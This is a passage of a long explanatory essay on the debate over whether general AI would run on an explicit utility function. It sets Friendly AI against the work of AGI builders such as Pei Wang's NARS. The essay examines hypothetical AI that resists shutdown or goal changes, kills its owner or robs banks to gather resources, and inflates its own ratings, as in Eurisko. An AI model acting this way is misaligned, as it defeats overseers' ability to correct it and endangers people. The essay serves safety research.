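# Whether general AI would run on an explicit utility function: AGI builders against the Friendly AI model

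## What a utility function is and what it means for a machine to have one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can deal with roughly the whole range of problems a human being can, unlike a program built for one task. Between about 2000 and 2014, a small number of researchers argued over what would drive such a machine. Some reasoned about a machine governed by a single fixed rule that scores every outcome and steers the machine toward the highest score. Others, who were trying to build general systems at the time, thought that no working mind would run that way. The dispute mattered because much of the case for treating AGI as a threat to human survival began with a machine pursuing one badly chosen aim very competently. If real machines would have no such aim, that case would at least need revising.

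### The parties

The first camp was based at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2001 its leading theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had begun a programme he called Friendly AI, which aimed to design a machine whose goals stay good for humans while it improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, did much of the public arguing in 2012. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the proposal as programming an AI's goal system "to want what we want" before the AI outgrows human control.

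The builders' designs differed a good deal, and they never formed a school. Pei Wang of Temple University had designed NARS, a reasoning system. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the company Novamente and founder of the AGI conference series, was working on a design called OpenCog. Joscha Bach built MicroPsi, a program that implements a psychological theory of needs. Richard Loosemore proposed motivating a machine through many weak constraints acting together.

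Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, stood somewhere between the camps. So did the mathematical agent theorists, first Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, and later Daniel Dewey, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They routinely worked with utility functions but disagreed about which kinds would be safe. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard took the technical dangers seriously but worried more about an AI that knows perfectly well what its rich and powerful owners want.

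Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard all accepted a list of statements from Muehlhauser, including that AGI was likely this century, that it posed a potential existential risk, and that a good result would take careful effort. Wang's assent, in the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), depended on what one meant by "AGI". The two sides disagreed about what sort of thing the machine would be, rather than about whether it could be dangerous.

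### Goals and utilities

A goal is something a system tries to bring about. A final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. A derived goal is one the system forms itself because it predicts that reaching it will help with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses filing a tax return as an example of a goal that is merely useful. Hardly anyone values a completed form for its own sake, but filing it prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things a person wants.

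A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A goal is either achieved or not, so it doesn't rank the different ways of achieving it. If a driverless taxi's goal is to reach the station, many routes will do, some quicker and some safer, and the goal doesn't specify how much risk to accept to save a minute. A utility function does, because it puts speed and safety on one scale.

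It also lets the agent deal with chance. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts, each of which yields nothing if it fails. The first has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second has a 0.5 chance of an outcome worth 20, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 = 10. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the second act, even though it fails half the time.

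The sizes of the numbers matter here as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 5 to a dry walk with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the numbers were 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes would keep their order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it would be worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

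### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive the numbers in a utility function from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The odds in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale, so it gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and all her choices stay the same.

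Von Neumann and Morgenstern then proved which preferences allow this treatment. They must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
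- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the same third prize, at the same probability, dilutes both.

An agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences over gambles meet all four conditions.

The theorem applies to the pattern of a machine's preferences, whatever process produces them. If a machine met the four conditions by looking up every answer in an enormous table, its preferences could be represented by a utility function just as well as those of a machine that calculated utilities.

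There is also no guarantee that a given agent meets the conditions. An agent with circular preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it accepts. That is a reason to avoid such preferences, but it doesn't prove that anyone does. The most famous violation of independence occurs in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In each, you draw one of a hundred tickets. In the first choice, you can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, you can take a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing, or one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays $2,500.

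No utilities for these sums fit both answers. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the certain $2,400 means that u(2,400) exceeds 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), and so 0.34 u(2,400) exceeds 0.33 u(2,500). The second answer requires the reverse. The theory can accommodate both answers if winning nothing after turning down a certainty counts as a different and worse outcome than simply winning nothing, but it is not obvious that people should accept this distinction just to save the theory.

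### Written in the machine or fitted to its behaviour

Saying that a machine has a utility function can mean two things. The machine may have an explicit utility function, a rule inside it that it uses to make choices. Or an observer may have watched its choices and found a function that would have produced them.

Economists and philosophers have debated the same ambiguity about human beings. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourists, who think preferences and utilities merely re-describe what people do, from mentalists, who think they capture something as real as an electron. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws the same contrast and finds that philosophers are typically mentalists. Dietrich and List are mentalists too, but they resist reducing mental states to brain processes. That leaves room for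 a middle case that matters for machines, in which a system could really have preferences that explain its behaviour without storing a number for anything.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended this kind of talk about machines long before the AGI dispute. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argues that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even an engineer with the complete program listing may need such descriptions, since simulating the program in its surroundings could be a billion times too slow.

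### Three claims that travel together

The builders' objections to the single-utility-function picture contain three claims, which the dispute often ran together:

1. The machine contains no written utility function.
2. No useful utility function describes the machine's behaviour.
3. The machine is therefore less dangerous.

Goertzel came close to all three in the spring of 2012. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he doubted that a highly intelligent system in the real world could be "strictly driven by explicit goals", because pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than other intelligent processes. This doubt was about what the machine contains. Six weeks later, in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he went much further and doubted that the conduct of a superhuman AGI would even be "usefully describable as optimizing anything". He compared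 people who call such a mind an optimiser to a dog who thinks of humans in terms of eating and mating. He also suspected that intelligent systems would drift away from foolish goals, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

A thermostat shows the difference between containing a utility function and being describable by one. A simple thermostat follows the rule that if the room is colder than the setting, it turns on the heating. It holds no scores for outcomes and estimates no probabilities. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not count it as an agent, since it only compares the temperature with a setpoint. Yet a utility function describes its behavior well. If we score each temperature by its closeness to the setting and assume that the thermostat does whatever raises the score, we can predict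 when it will switch.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to calculate how useful it is to describe a system by a utility function. (Orseau is the agent theorist who took part in the earlier debate.) The method starts with even odds on two hypotheses. The system may be a device, described by a mapping from inputs to outputs, or an agent, described by a utility function and some rate of error in pursuing it. Bayes' rule then shifts the odds toward whichever hypothesis better predicted the observed behaviour. In the most general version, shorter descriptions start with more weight. A falling stone is classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is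 clearly classed as an agent even when it plays without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its vast list of apparently arbitrary weights.

AlphaGo's network is the more telling case for AGI, because describing it by goals works almost as well even though no goal is written in it. A system whose goals change can still fit such a description almost as well. Orseau and his co-authors added a version in which the system may switch goals with probability 1/(t+1) at step t, and it could still count as an agent if it switched rarely.

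A utility function fitted to a machine's behaviour can describe that behaviour well in familiar conditions and mislead badly outside them. If an ordinary thermostat's heater is replaced with a cooler, for example, the thermostat will go on chilling a cold room. *Discovering Agents* (2022) reserves the word "agent" for systems that would adapt if they learned that their actions had new consequences. The thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so on this account the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is more lenient and holds that a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

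The thermostat is harmless because it controls only one switch, not because it lacks a written utility function. If it had an explicit function over temperatures and a routine for computing expectations, it could still only turn the heating on and off.

A human being is the better test of the claim about danger. Nobody has found a table of utilities that people consult before they act. A fitted utility function matches people's behavior less well than a thermostat's, as the Allais choices show, and Hibbard added that a person's preferences change with experience ("propaganda works"). Bostrom, who disagrees with the builders' conclusions, granted that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift. The fit is still of some use, since someone who wants coffee and believes the café has some will tend to go there. Even so, a human being comes fairly close to satisfying the first two claims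 on the list.

Human beings are dangerous. Muehlhauser's list of agreed statements included one that humans are on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy us and people are often stupid, and the builders who saw it did not object. A ruler with muddled and shifting preferences can start a war. So a machine without a written utility function could still be dangerous, even if no utility function fitted its behaviour at all. A particular design may be safe, but the argument for that has to rest on what it would do with its abilities.

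Wang told Muehlhauser that an AI working with insufficient knowledge and resources could not be guaranteed safe, whatever goals its designers gave it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also thought a guarantee unlikely. The builders were less hopeful about this than the Singularity Institute, which was looking for a goal system that would stay safe as the machine grew more capable.

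## The single top-level goal in Friendly AI and the danger it was meant to prevent

The institute's search for a safe goal system began with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document nearly as long as a book. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be Friendly from the time it could make real plans in the world through every later stage of its growth. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he expected such safeguards to fail in the long run. Goertzel wrote in a blurb that the document was the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but in 2002 he published criticisms of its goal system.

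### One supergoal and everything derived from it

Yudkowsky calls a final goal a supergoal and a derived goal a subgoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal in the design. Everything else the machine does, including improving itself, is desirable only because the machine predicts that it will serve Friendliness. The machine improves itself because it predicts that this will produce a more capable future AI that is still Friendly and will therefore do more good. If it stopped believing any part of that prediction, it would have no reason to improve itself.

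In Yudkowsky's worked example, a machine rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so it chooses A. The total desirability of A is the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one of the goals A serves then loses value, so that doing A is worth only 19, A's total desirability falls to 10.06. E's desirability automatically falls to 8.35, because it comes entirely from A's.

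Subgoals exist to save computation. With enough computing power, a machine could do without them and predict how well each possible action would fulfil the supergoal. Yudkowsky thought a goal system should regard itself as an approximation to this ideal. In its cleanest form, the system contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions, and a subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another.

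In this design, a goal is desirable only if it leads to Friendliness, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule the machine's other goals. Curiosity, for example, is valuable only as a means to Friendliness, so it can't take over from it. Yudkowsky complained that people discussing AI kept raising the theory of the "rogue subgoal", in which a means displaces its end, however often he answered it. He wrote that a subgoal can't promote or protect itself, because a higher-level process makes all the decisions and evaluates each one by how well it is expected to fulfill the supergoal.

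He did not think people work this way. One could locate a person's supergoals in their philosophy, their emotions or their pleasures and pains, and he called the arrangement a "godawful mess". Someone who drives to work probably gets into the car by reflex, and only starts treating that as a subgoal when the keys are missing. His claim was about a design that engineers could choose. He thought that even if they had to compromise on it, a machine that regarded the clean design as correct could repair the resulting mistakes.

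Habit was one way a subgoal might outlive its purpose. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has learned the shortcut of starting with "six", answers "six-thirteen". To prevent such errors, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to record where each shortcut came from, so that it could drop the shortcut once the goal behind it lapsed. He expected greater intelligence to make the remaining errors rarer. But he conceded that habit could cause a catastrophe if it affected decisions about the goal system, and he wanted the machine to check all such decisions consciously and far into the future. These checks take time and computing power, and Wang assumed an intelligent system would always be short of both.

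### Why the machine would keep its goal

Yudkowsky was designing for what he called a seed AI, a machine that can understand and rewrite its own code. Such a machine might also rewrite its goals. He thought no outside constraint could prevent this for long, and that if the AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He expected it to stay Friendly because it would judge a change to its goals in the same way as any other action. It would predict that adding unFriendly content to its goal system would probably lead it to do unFriendly things, and it would reject the change because those things are undesirable by its current goals.

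Yudkowsky compared this with a sorting algorithm. If someone replaces an AI's fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI will switch back when it notices, and if it has lost all memory of the fast routine, it will eventually reinvent it. A feature that serves the supergoal can survive self-modification because the AI has a reason to restore it, which it lacks for an arbitrary feature. A programmer could make a young AI believe the sky was green, but a mature one would find the anomaly and correct it. Yudkowsky therefore opposed adding standalone prohibitions like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

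Yudkowsky considered the real case of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko could modify its own rules, and one rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat's remedy was a small core of code that the rest of the program could not alter. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not later. He thought a mature AI would have to understand what its ratings were for and see that inflating them defeated the purpose.

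This argument covers only changes that the machine considers and whose effects it can predict, not those that happen without a decision, as when a habit forms. The machine would also preserve a bad supergoal as readily as a good one, which Yudkowsky illustrated with the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. If the AI is solving the problem in order to be Friendly and is clever enough to carry out this plan, it should see that the plan defeats its purpose. But if its programmers have made the solution its only supergoal, the plan serves that goal, and the AI has no reason to reject it.

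Yudkowsky also did not want the machine to keep its first description of Friendliness for ever. He listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the tendencies that designers should avoid. The machine was to treat what the programmers wrote about Friendliness as evidence of what they believed it to be, and could revise the description as it learned more. He hoped for an AI that would get Friendliness right even if all its programmers got it wrong. He admitted that some circularity might be unavoidable, since the goal system would be judging its own parts. The design's single top-level goal is therefore not quite the fixed utility function that the builders attacked.

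### From desirability to utility functions

Yudkowsky explained the 2001 goal system in terms of "desirability" and "expected supergoal fulfillment" and used little of the vocabulary of decision theory. He mentioned "utility" in passing, as when he remarked that chess pieces have no intrinsic utility because the supergoal is winning. Still, the structure is close to expected utility maximization. If U(o) measures how well an outcome o fulfils the supergoal, the system's ideal machine picks the action with the highest expected U. Unlike an expected utility maximizer, it also treats its current idea of U as possibly mistaken.

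Over the next decade, the language shifted towards utility functions. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Yudkowsky wrote of optimisation processes in a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, and of utility functions by 2011. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm specified that the goal system they had in mind was "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". This made the reasoning easier to state precisely, but a reader who met Friendly AI in this form could easily miss that the original design let the machine correct its understanding of the goal.

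### The risk model

The case for danger, as it stood by 2012, can be reconstructed as five premises:

1. An advanced AI has stable final goals.
2. It pursues them very effectively.
3. Most such goals yield the same intermediate goals, including survival, resources and protection of the goals themselves.
4. An imprecise statement of human values, pursued in this way, is disastrous.
5. People must therefore design the final goal correctly beforehand.

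Premises 1 and 2 don't specify the machine's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis doesn't depend on there being no moral truths. Even if moral truths exist, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to be moved by them.

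Premise 3 is the claim of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky had already described in 2001 as "convergent subgoals". He noted that most goal systems would favour a future containing an effective agent with the same goals, and that many would gain at least a little from turning the whole solar system into computing hardware. He did not consider this "a killer problem", because in a Friendly AI such subgoals could not override Friendliness.

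Omohundro made convergence the centre of the argument. He identified several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them:

- to model its own workings and improve itself
- to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function
- to act more like a rational economic agent
- to protect its utility function from modification, and its means of measuring utility from corruption
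- to protect itself from harm
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently

Omohundro's standard example, which he worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), was a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If it expected its owner to keep trying, it would have a reason to kill the owner, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also have a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would even resist being changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

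Bostrom called this last tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing, though it will change its subgoals as it learns. He considered this tendency more fundamental than survival in one sense, because a program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy as long as some agent with the same goals continues to exist.

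Convergence is a tendency with exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might discard part of its utility function if storing it would take more resources than it is likely to be worth, or it might already have a final goal of becoming compassionate. Survival is not always useful either. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can pursue those goals alone. These exceptions do little to make an arbitrary goal safe.

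For premise 4, Muehlhauser and Helm told a story about a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone recites to it.

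The genie is dangerous because its superpower lets it use methods nobody would anticipate, and its literalness makes it follow precise rules without a person's common sense. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Telling it to satisfy people's desires is also risky, because desires conflict, both within a person and between people, and it might be easier for the genie to rewire us all to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

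Muehlhauser and Helm offered the story as an aid to intuition, and it is persuasive about the moral theories, since it is hard to name one that could safely be given to such a genie. But the story assumes that the genie takes instructions literally. They defended this by saying that common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind need not share. That makes a literal-minded superintelligence conceivable, but it does not show that the methods people actually use to build an AI would produce one. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had already argued over a similar case involving smiley faces.

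If the machine protects its goals and is too powerful to overrule, nobody can correct it later, and premise 5 follows. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that setting the goals in advance might be the only lasting solution. Omohundro also wanted cooperative goals built in, along with laws and enforcement. He supposed that a "criminal" system might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid imprisonment, but that could work only while someone was strong enough to imprison it.

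### Where the argument needs a utility function

Premise 2 doesn't need a utility function at all. It is about how well the machine achieves its goals, whatever form they take.

Premise 1 needs goals that last, and an explicit utility function is only one way to make them last. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro told AGI researchers that he didn't care whether a system ran on neural nets, production systems or theorem provers. Its goals might at first be implicit in an algorithm, but he expected the system to write them out as an explicit utility function as it improved itself and became a more rational agent. Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity likewise applies to any agent that can foresee how its goals will affect its later conduct. However, an agent with a reason to keep a goal may still fail to keep it. If a machine's goals shift through ordinary learning, in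 ways it can't foresee or control, premise 1 may be false of it.

Much of premise 3 holds even without a written utility function. Any machine with a long-term project will usually do better if it keeps running and has resources to use. But the prediction that it would acquire resources without limit depends on the machine behaving like a maximiser, which it could do without consulting any stored utilities. Bostrom imagined an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility, then after making them it may go on acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as each check makes success slightly more certain and nothing else it could do is worth more. A machine that stopped when it judged the job done would not do this.

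In the Golem Genie story, premise 4 concerns a statement of values that the machine carries out to the letter. This version best fits an explicit utility function. A broader version requires only that the machine end up with persistent aims that differ from ours in some important respect, which it could pick up from training or experience.

Premise 5 depends the most on the single top-level goal, because it requires designers to get a final goal right in advance and assumes the machine will keep it. If a working mind has no such goal, or its goals drift regardless of what was written at the start, designers can't make it safe this way. The machine might still resist being switched off or take resources that people need.

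## Derived goals and goal alienation in NARS

In Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a goal can persist after the purpose that produced it is gone. Yudkowsky's design ruled this out by giving subgoals no value apart from the supergoal they serve. Wang thinks no machine in a realistic environment could maintain that dependence. NARS also has no supergoal. Hahm, Xu and Wang explain in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (2021) that each new copy starts without goals and acquires its first ones while running. If it runs for long enough, it may stop pursuing even those.

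### Beliefs under insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition he calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR). *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) breaks AIKR into three requirements. The machine has fixed processing power and memory. Problems can arrive at any moment, and a solution may lose its value if it comes late. The machine must also accept input on any subject, as long as it can read the format. A chess program playing against the clock meets the first two requirements but not the third, because it only accepts input about chess.

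Under these conditions, the machine can't treat any of its knowledge about the world as a permanent axiom, which is why the system is "non-axiomatic". Each belief carries two numbers. The frequency f is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence c shows how much evidence there is:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of supporting evidence, w is the total amount, and k is a constant, normally 1. Suppose a machine has seen ten swans, nine of them white, and each counts as one unit of evidence. Its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If it had seen only one swan, and that swan was white, the belief would have a frequency of 1 but a confidence of 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, because new evidence could always turn up.

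If two beliefs about the same statement rest on separate evidence, NARS combines them by the revision rule, which adds up the evidence. With k = 1, the amount of evidence behind a confidence c is c/(1 − c). If their evidence overlaps, the system chooses one belief instead, to avoid counting the same observation twice.

### From a goal and a belief to a new goal

Goals in NARS are always events. Designers and users supply the input goals. The system produces derived goals by backward inference. If it has the goal C and believes that A leads to C, it can derive A as a goal.

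Wang, Li and Hammer entered two statements into OpenNARS, an open-source version of the program: that Michael sold a car and that Michael became rich. From this one case it formed the belief that people get rich after selling a car, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.31. When given the goal of being rich, it derived the goal of selling a car, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.28. This is a poor inference, since one event following another is weak evidence that the first caused the second. Wang and colleagues accept that such mistakes will be common and rely on later evidence, such as people who sell their cars and stay poor, to correct them.

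The two numbers attached to a goal are its desire-value, formally defined as the truth-value of the claim that the event implies a desired state, D. D is a theoretical device that stands for all the system's current goals taken together, and the system doesn't store it as a statement. The frequency of a desire-value therefore gives the balance of reasons for and against wanting the event, and the confidence shows how much evidence that balance is based on. The deduction formula multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get the new confidence. An input goal has a default confidence of 0.9, so the car-selling goal gets a confidence of 0.31 × 0.9, or about 0.28.

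Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, deny that desire-values are an explicit utility function, although the machine stores them as numbers and uses them to choose what to do. The notes contrast NARS with expected-utility theory because nobody gives NARS a probability function or a utility function. A desire-value scores only a single event, and it changes as the system relates that event to more of its goals. Nor are desire-values supposed to approximate a fixed standard, because D has no content beyond the current goals and changes when they do. Yudkowsky's design did include such a standard, Friendliness, which the machine could be mistaken about.

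### When a goal becomes active

NARS does not pursue a derived goal immediately. If it did, it might begin an operation for the sake of one goal and then find that it had ruined a more important one. Wang gives this reason in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. A derived goal first goes into the desire-value of the event concerned, along with any earlier evidence about whether that event is desirable. NARS then pursues the event only if its expected desirability d is above a threshold T:

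d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5 > T

With no evidence, c is 0 and d is 0.5. As confidence approaches 1, d approaches f. Hahm, Xu and Wang call the threshold a personality parameter, because a higher one makes the system more cautious. With a threshold of 0.8, an event with a frequency of 1 needs a confidence above 0.6, which takes more than 1.5 units of evidence. The goal of selling a car has a d of 0.64, so it would stay inactive. Four derivations of that strength, each from independent evidence, would activate it.

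Consider an office robot with a threshold of 0.8. A user gives it the goal of keeping the plants healthy, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The robot has one unit of evidence that opening the blinds keeps plants healthy, so that belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. By backward inference, it derives the goal of opening the blinds, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This gives

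d = 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.725

and the goal stays dormant.

Another user then asks the robot to keep the room comfortable. It is winter, and the robot has one unit of evidence that opening the blinds makes the room comfortable, because it lets in the sun. It derives the goal of opening the blinds a second time, again with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. The second derivation uses a different goal and a different belief, so the revision rule can pool the two. Each is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82 units of evidence, which makes about 1.64 in all:

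c = 1.64 / (1.64 + 1) ≈ 0.62

d = 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.5 ≈ 0.81

The goal is now active. The robot first checks whether the blinds are already open, in which case it has nothing to do. If they are closed and it has an operation for opening them, it carries out that operation. Otherwise it derives further goals, such as moving to the window.

### What happens when the parent goal is forgotten

A desire-value determines whether NARS pursues an event, but the system must first give the event some attention, which it allocates using a separate number called priority. NARS keeps its goals and beliefs in "bags", containers of fixed size from which it draws items at random, favoring those with higher priority. It groups these items under concepts, which it also keeps in a bag. In each working cycle, NARS draws a concept, then draws a task (such as a goal or a question) and a belief from it. It applies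 whatever inference rules fit the pair and returns the items with adjusted priorities. NARS forgets by letting priorities decay over time and, when a bag is full, removing the item with the lowest priority to make room for a new one. In his notes on *Memory and Control*, Wang concedes that this part of the design is less mature than the logic.

Suppose the office plants die and nobody mentions comfort again. The two input goals lose priority and eventually drop out of the robot's memory. The goal of opening the blinds has its own desire-value and priority, so it can outlast them. If it does, its confidence is still 0.62 and its d is still 0.81, and the robot continues to open the blinds. NARS keeps a limited record of where a derived goal came from but treats the goal as independent. In Yudkowsky's design, the goal would have lost its value when its parent goals did.

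The derived goal may not last either, because its priority also decays. It is more likely to survive if the robot keeps deriving it or finds it relevant to the current situation. An input goal can disappear in the same way, however much the designers care about it, so Hahm and colleagues suggest re-entering such a goal from time to time.

### Means that become ends

By August, opening the blinds makes the office too hot. The robot may still open them every morning, even though it derived that goal to keep the office comfortable. Wang calls this goal alienation. A derived goal becomes an end in itself, and achieving it may have little to do with the original goal or may even interfere with it.

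An ordinary subroutine can't behave like this, because it runs only as part of the program that called it. If you cancel a print job, the routine preparing its pages stops too. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) describes traditional systems as having trees of goals. Each subgoal exists only as a means to the root goal and only while the root goal exists, so an analyst can usually consider the root goal alone. In NARS, an analyst who looked only at the input goals could miss the goals that control the machine.

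Wang borrowed the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that a motive can become independent of its source. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport opposed theories, including Freud's, that explained all adult motives by a few needs or instincts shared by everyone. He thought adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then sustain themselves. A sailor may first love the sea because it earns him a living, and still crave it after becoming a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards lose him money. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," Allport wrote, and Wang likewise says the relation between a derived goal and its parent may be only historical.

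Allport also cited animal experiments, including one in which rats that had learned a long, difficult route kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. That might just be habit. The sailor is a better example of a new end, because his longing persists, and may even grow, when he has no chance to act on it.

William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had objected to an earlier version of the theory that if practised activities turned into motives, walking and dressing should become stronger drives as we get better at them. Allport answered that a skill has motivating force of its own only while it is incomplete. A learner is eager to master driving, but an experienced driver uses the car to get somewhere. Interests such as art or science last because nobody perfects them. In NARS, by contrast, a derived goal can persist whether or not anything about it is unfinished,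 because the system stores it separately from its parent. Allport's examples make it plausible that means become ends in people, but they aren't evidence for the mechanism in NARS.

Wang argues from AIKR that alienation is unavoidable. The system would need too much memory and time to remember how it derived every goal and to check this each time it worked on one. Even the goal of opening the blinds has two parents, each of which could have had parents of its own. A derived goal may also keep its value after a parent disappears, since other goals may need it or the parent may return. Because the system's beliefs only summarise its experience, it may pursue B to achieve A and find that B has made A impossible.

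Designers could allow a system to derive only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones. Wang agrees this is possible, but he says the result would be a conventional computer, which does literally what its users ask and has no intelligence. He concludes that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence.

This is too strong, because proof is not the only alternative. A system could record the parent goals of its most important goals and reconsider a goal when its parents lapse, much as Yudkowsky wanted his machine to record where each shortcut came from. The limited record in NARS is already a step toward this. Such checks would miss some cases, because the system would have to discard some records and some of its beliefs would be wrong. Wang therefore has good reason to expect some alienation in any machine that works under AIKR, but the amount would depend on how many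 resources the designers devoted to checking.

Wang also thinks alienation is often useful, and credits it for the autonomy, initiative and originality of intelligent systems. People enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these once served. Many of the most successful scientists and athletes enjoy the work itself rather than treating it only as a way to get money or fame. But in these cases, most of the benefit goes to the people who have the new motives. A machine's alienated goals might make it more inventive without helping whoever gave it the original ones. Wang himself holds that controlling such a machine depends as much on its experience as on the choice of its original goals.

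### The 2021 demonstrations

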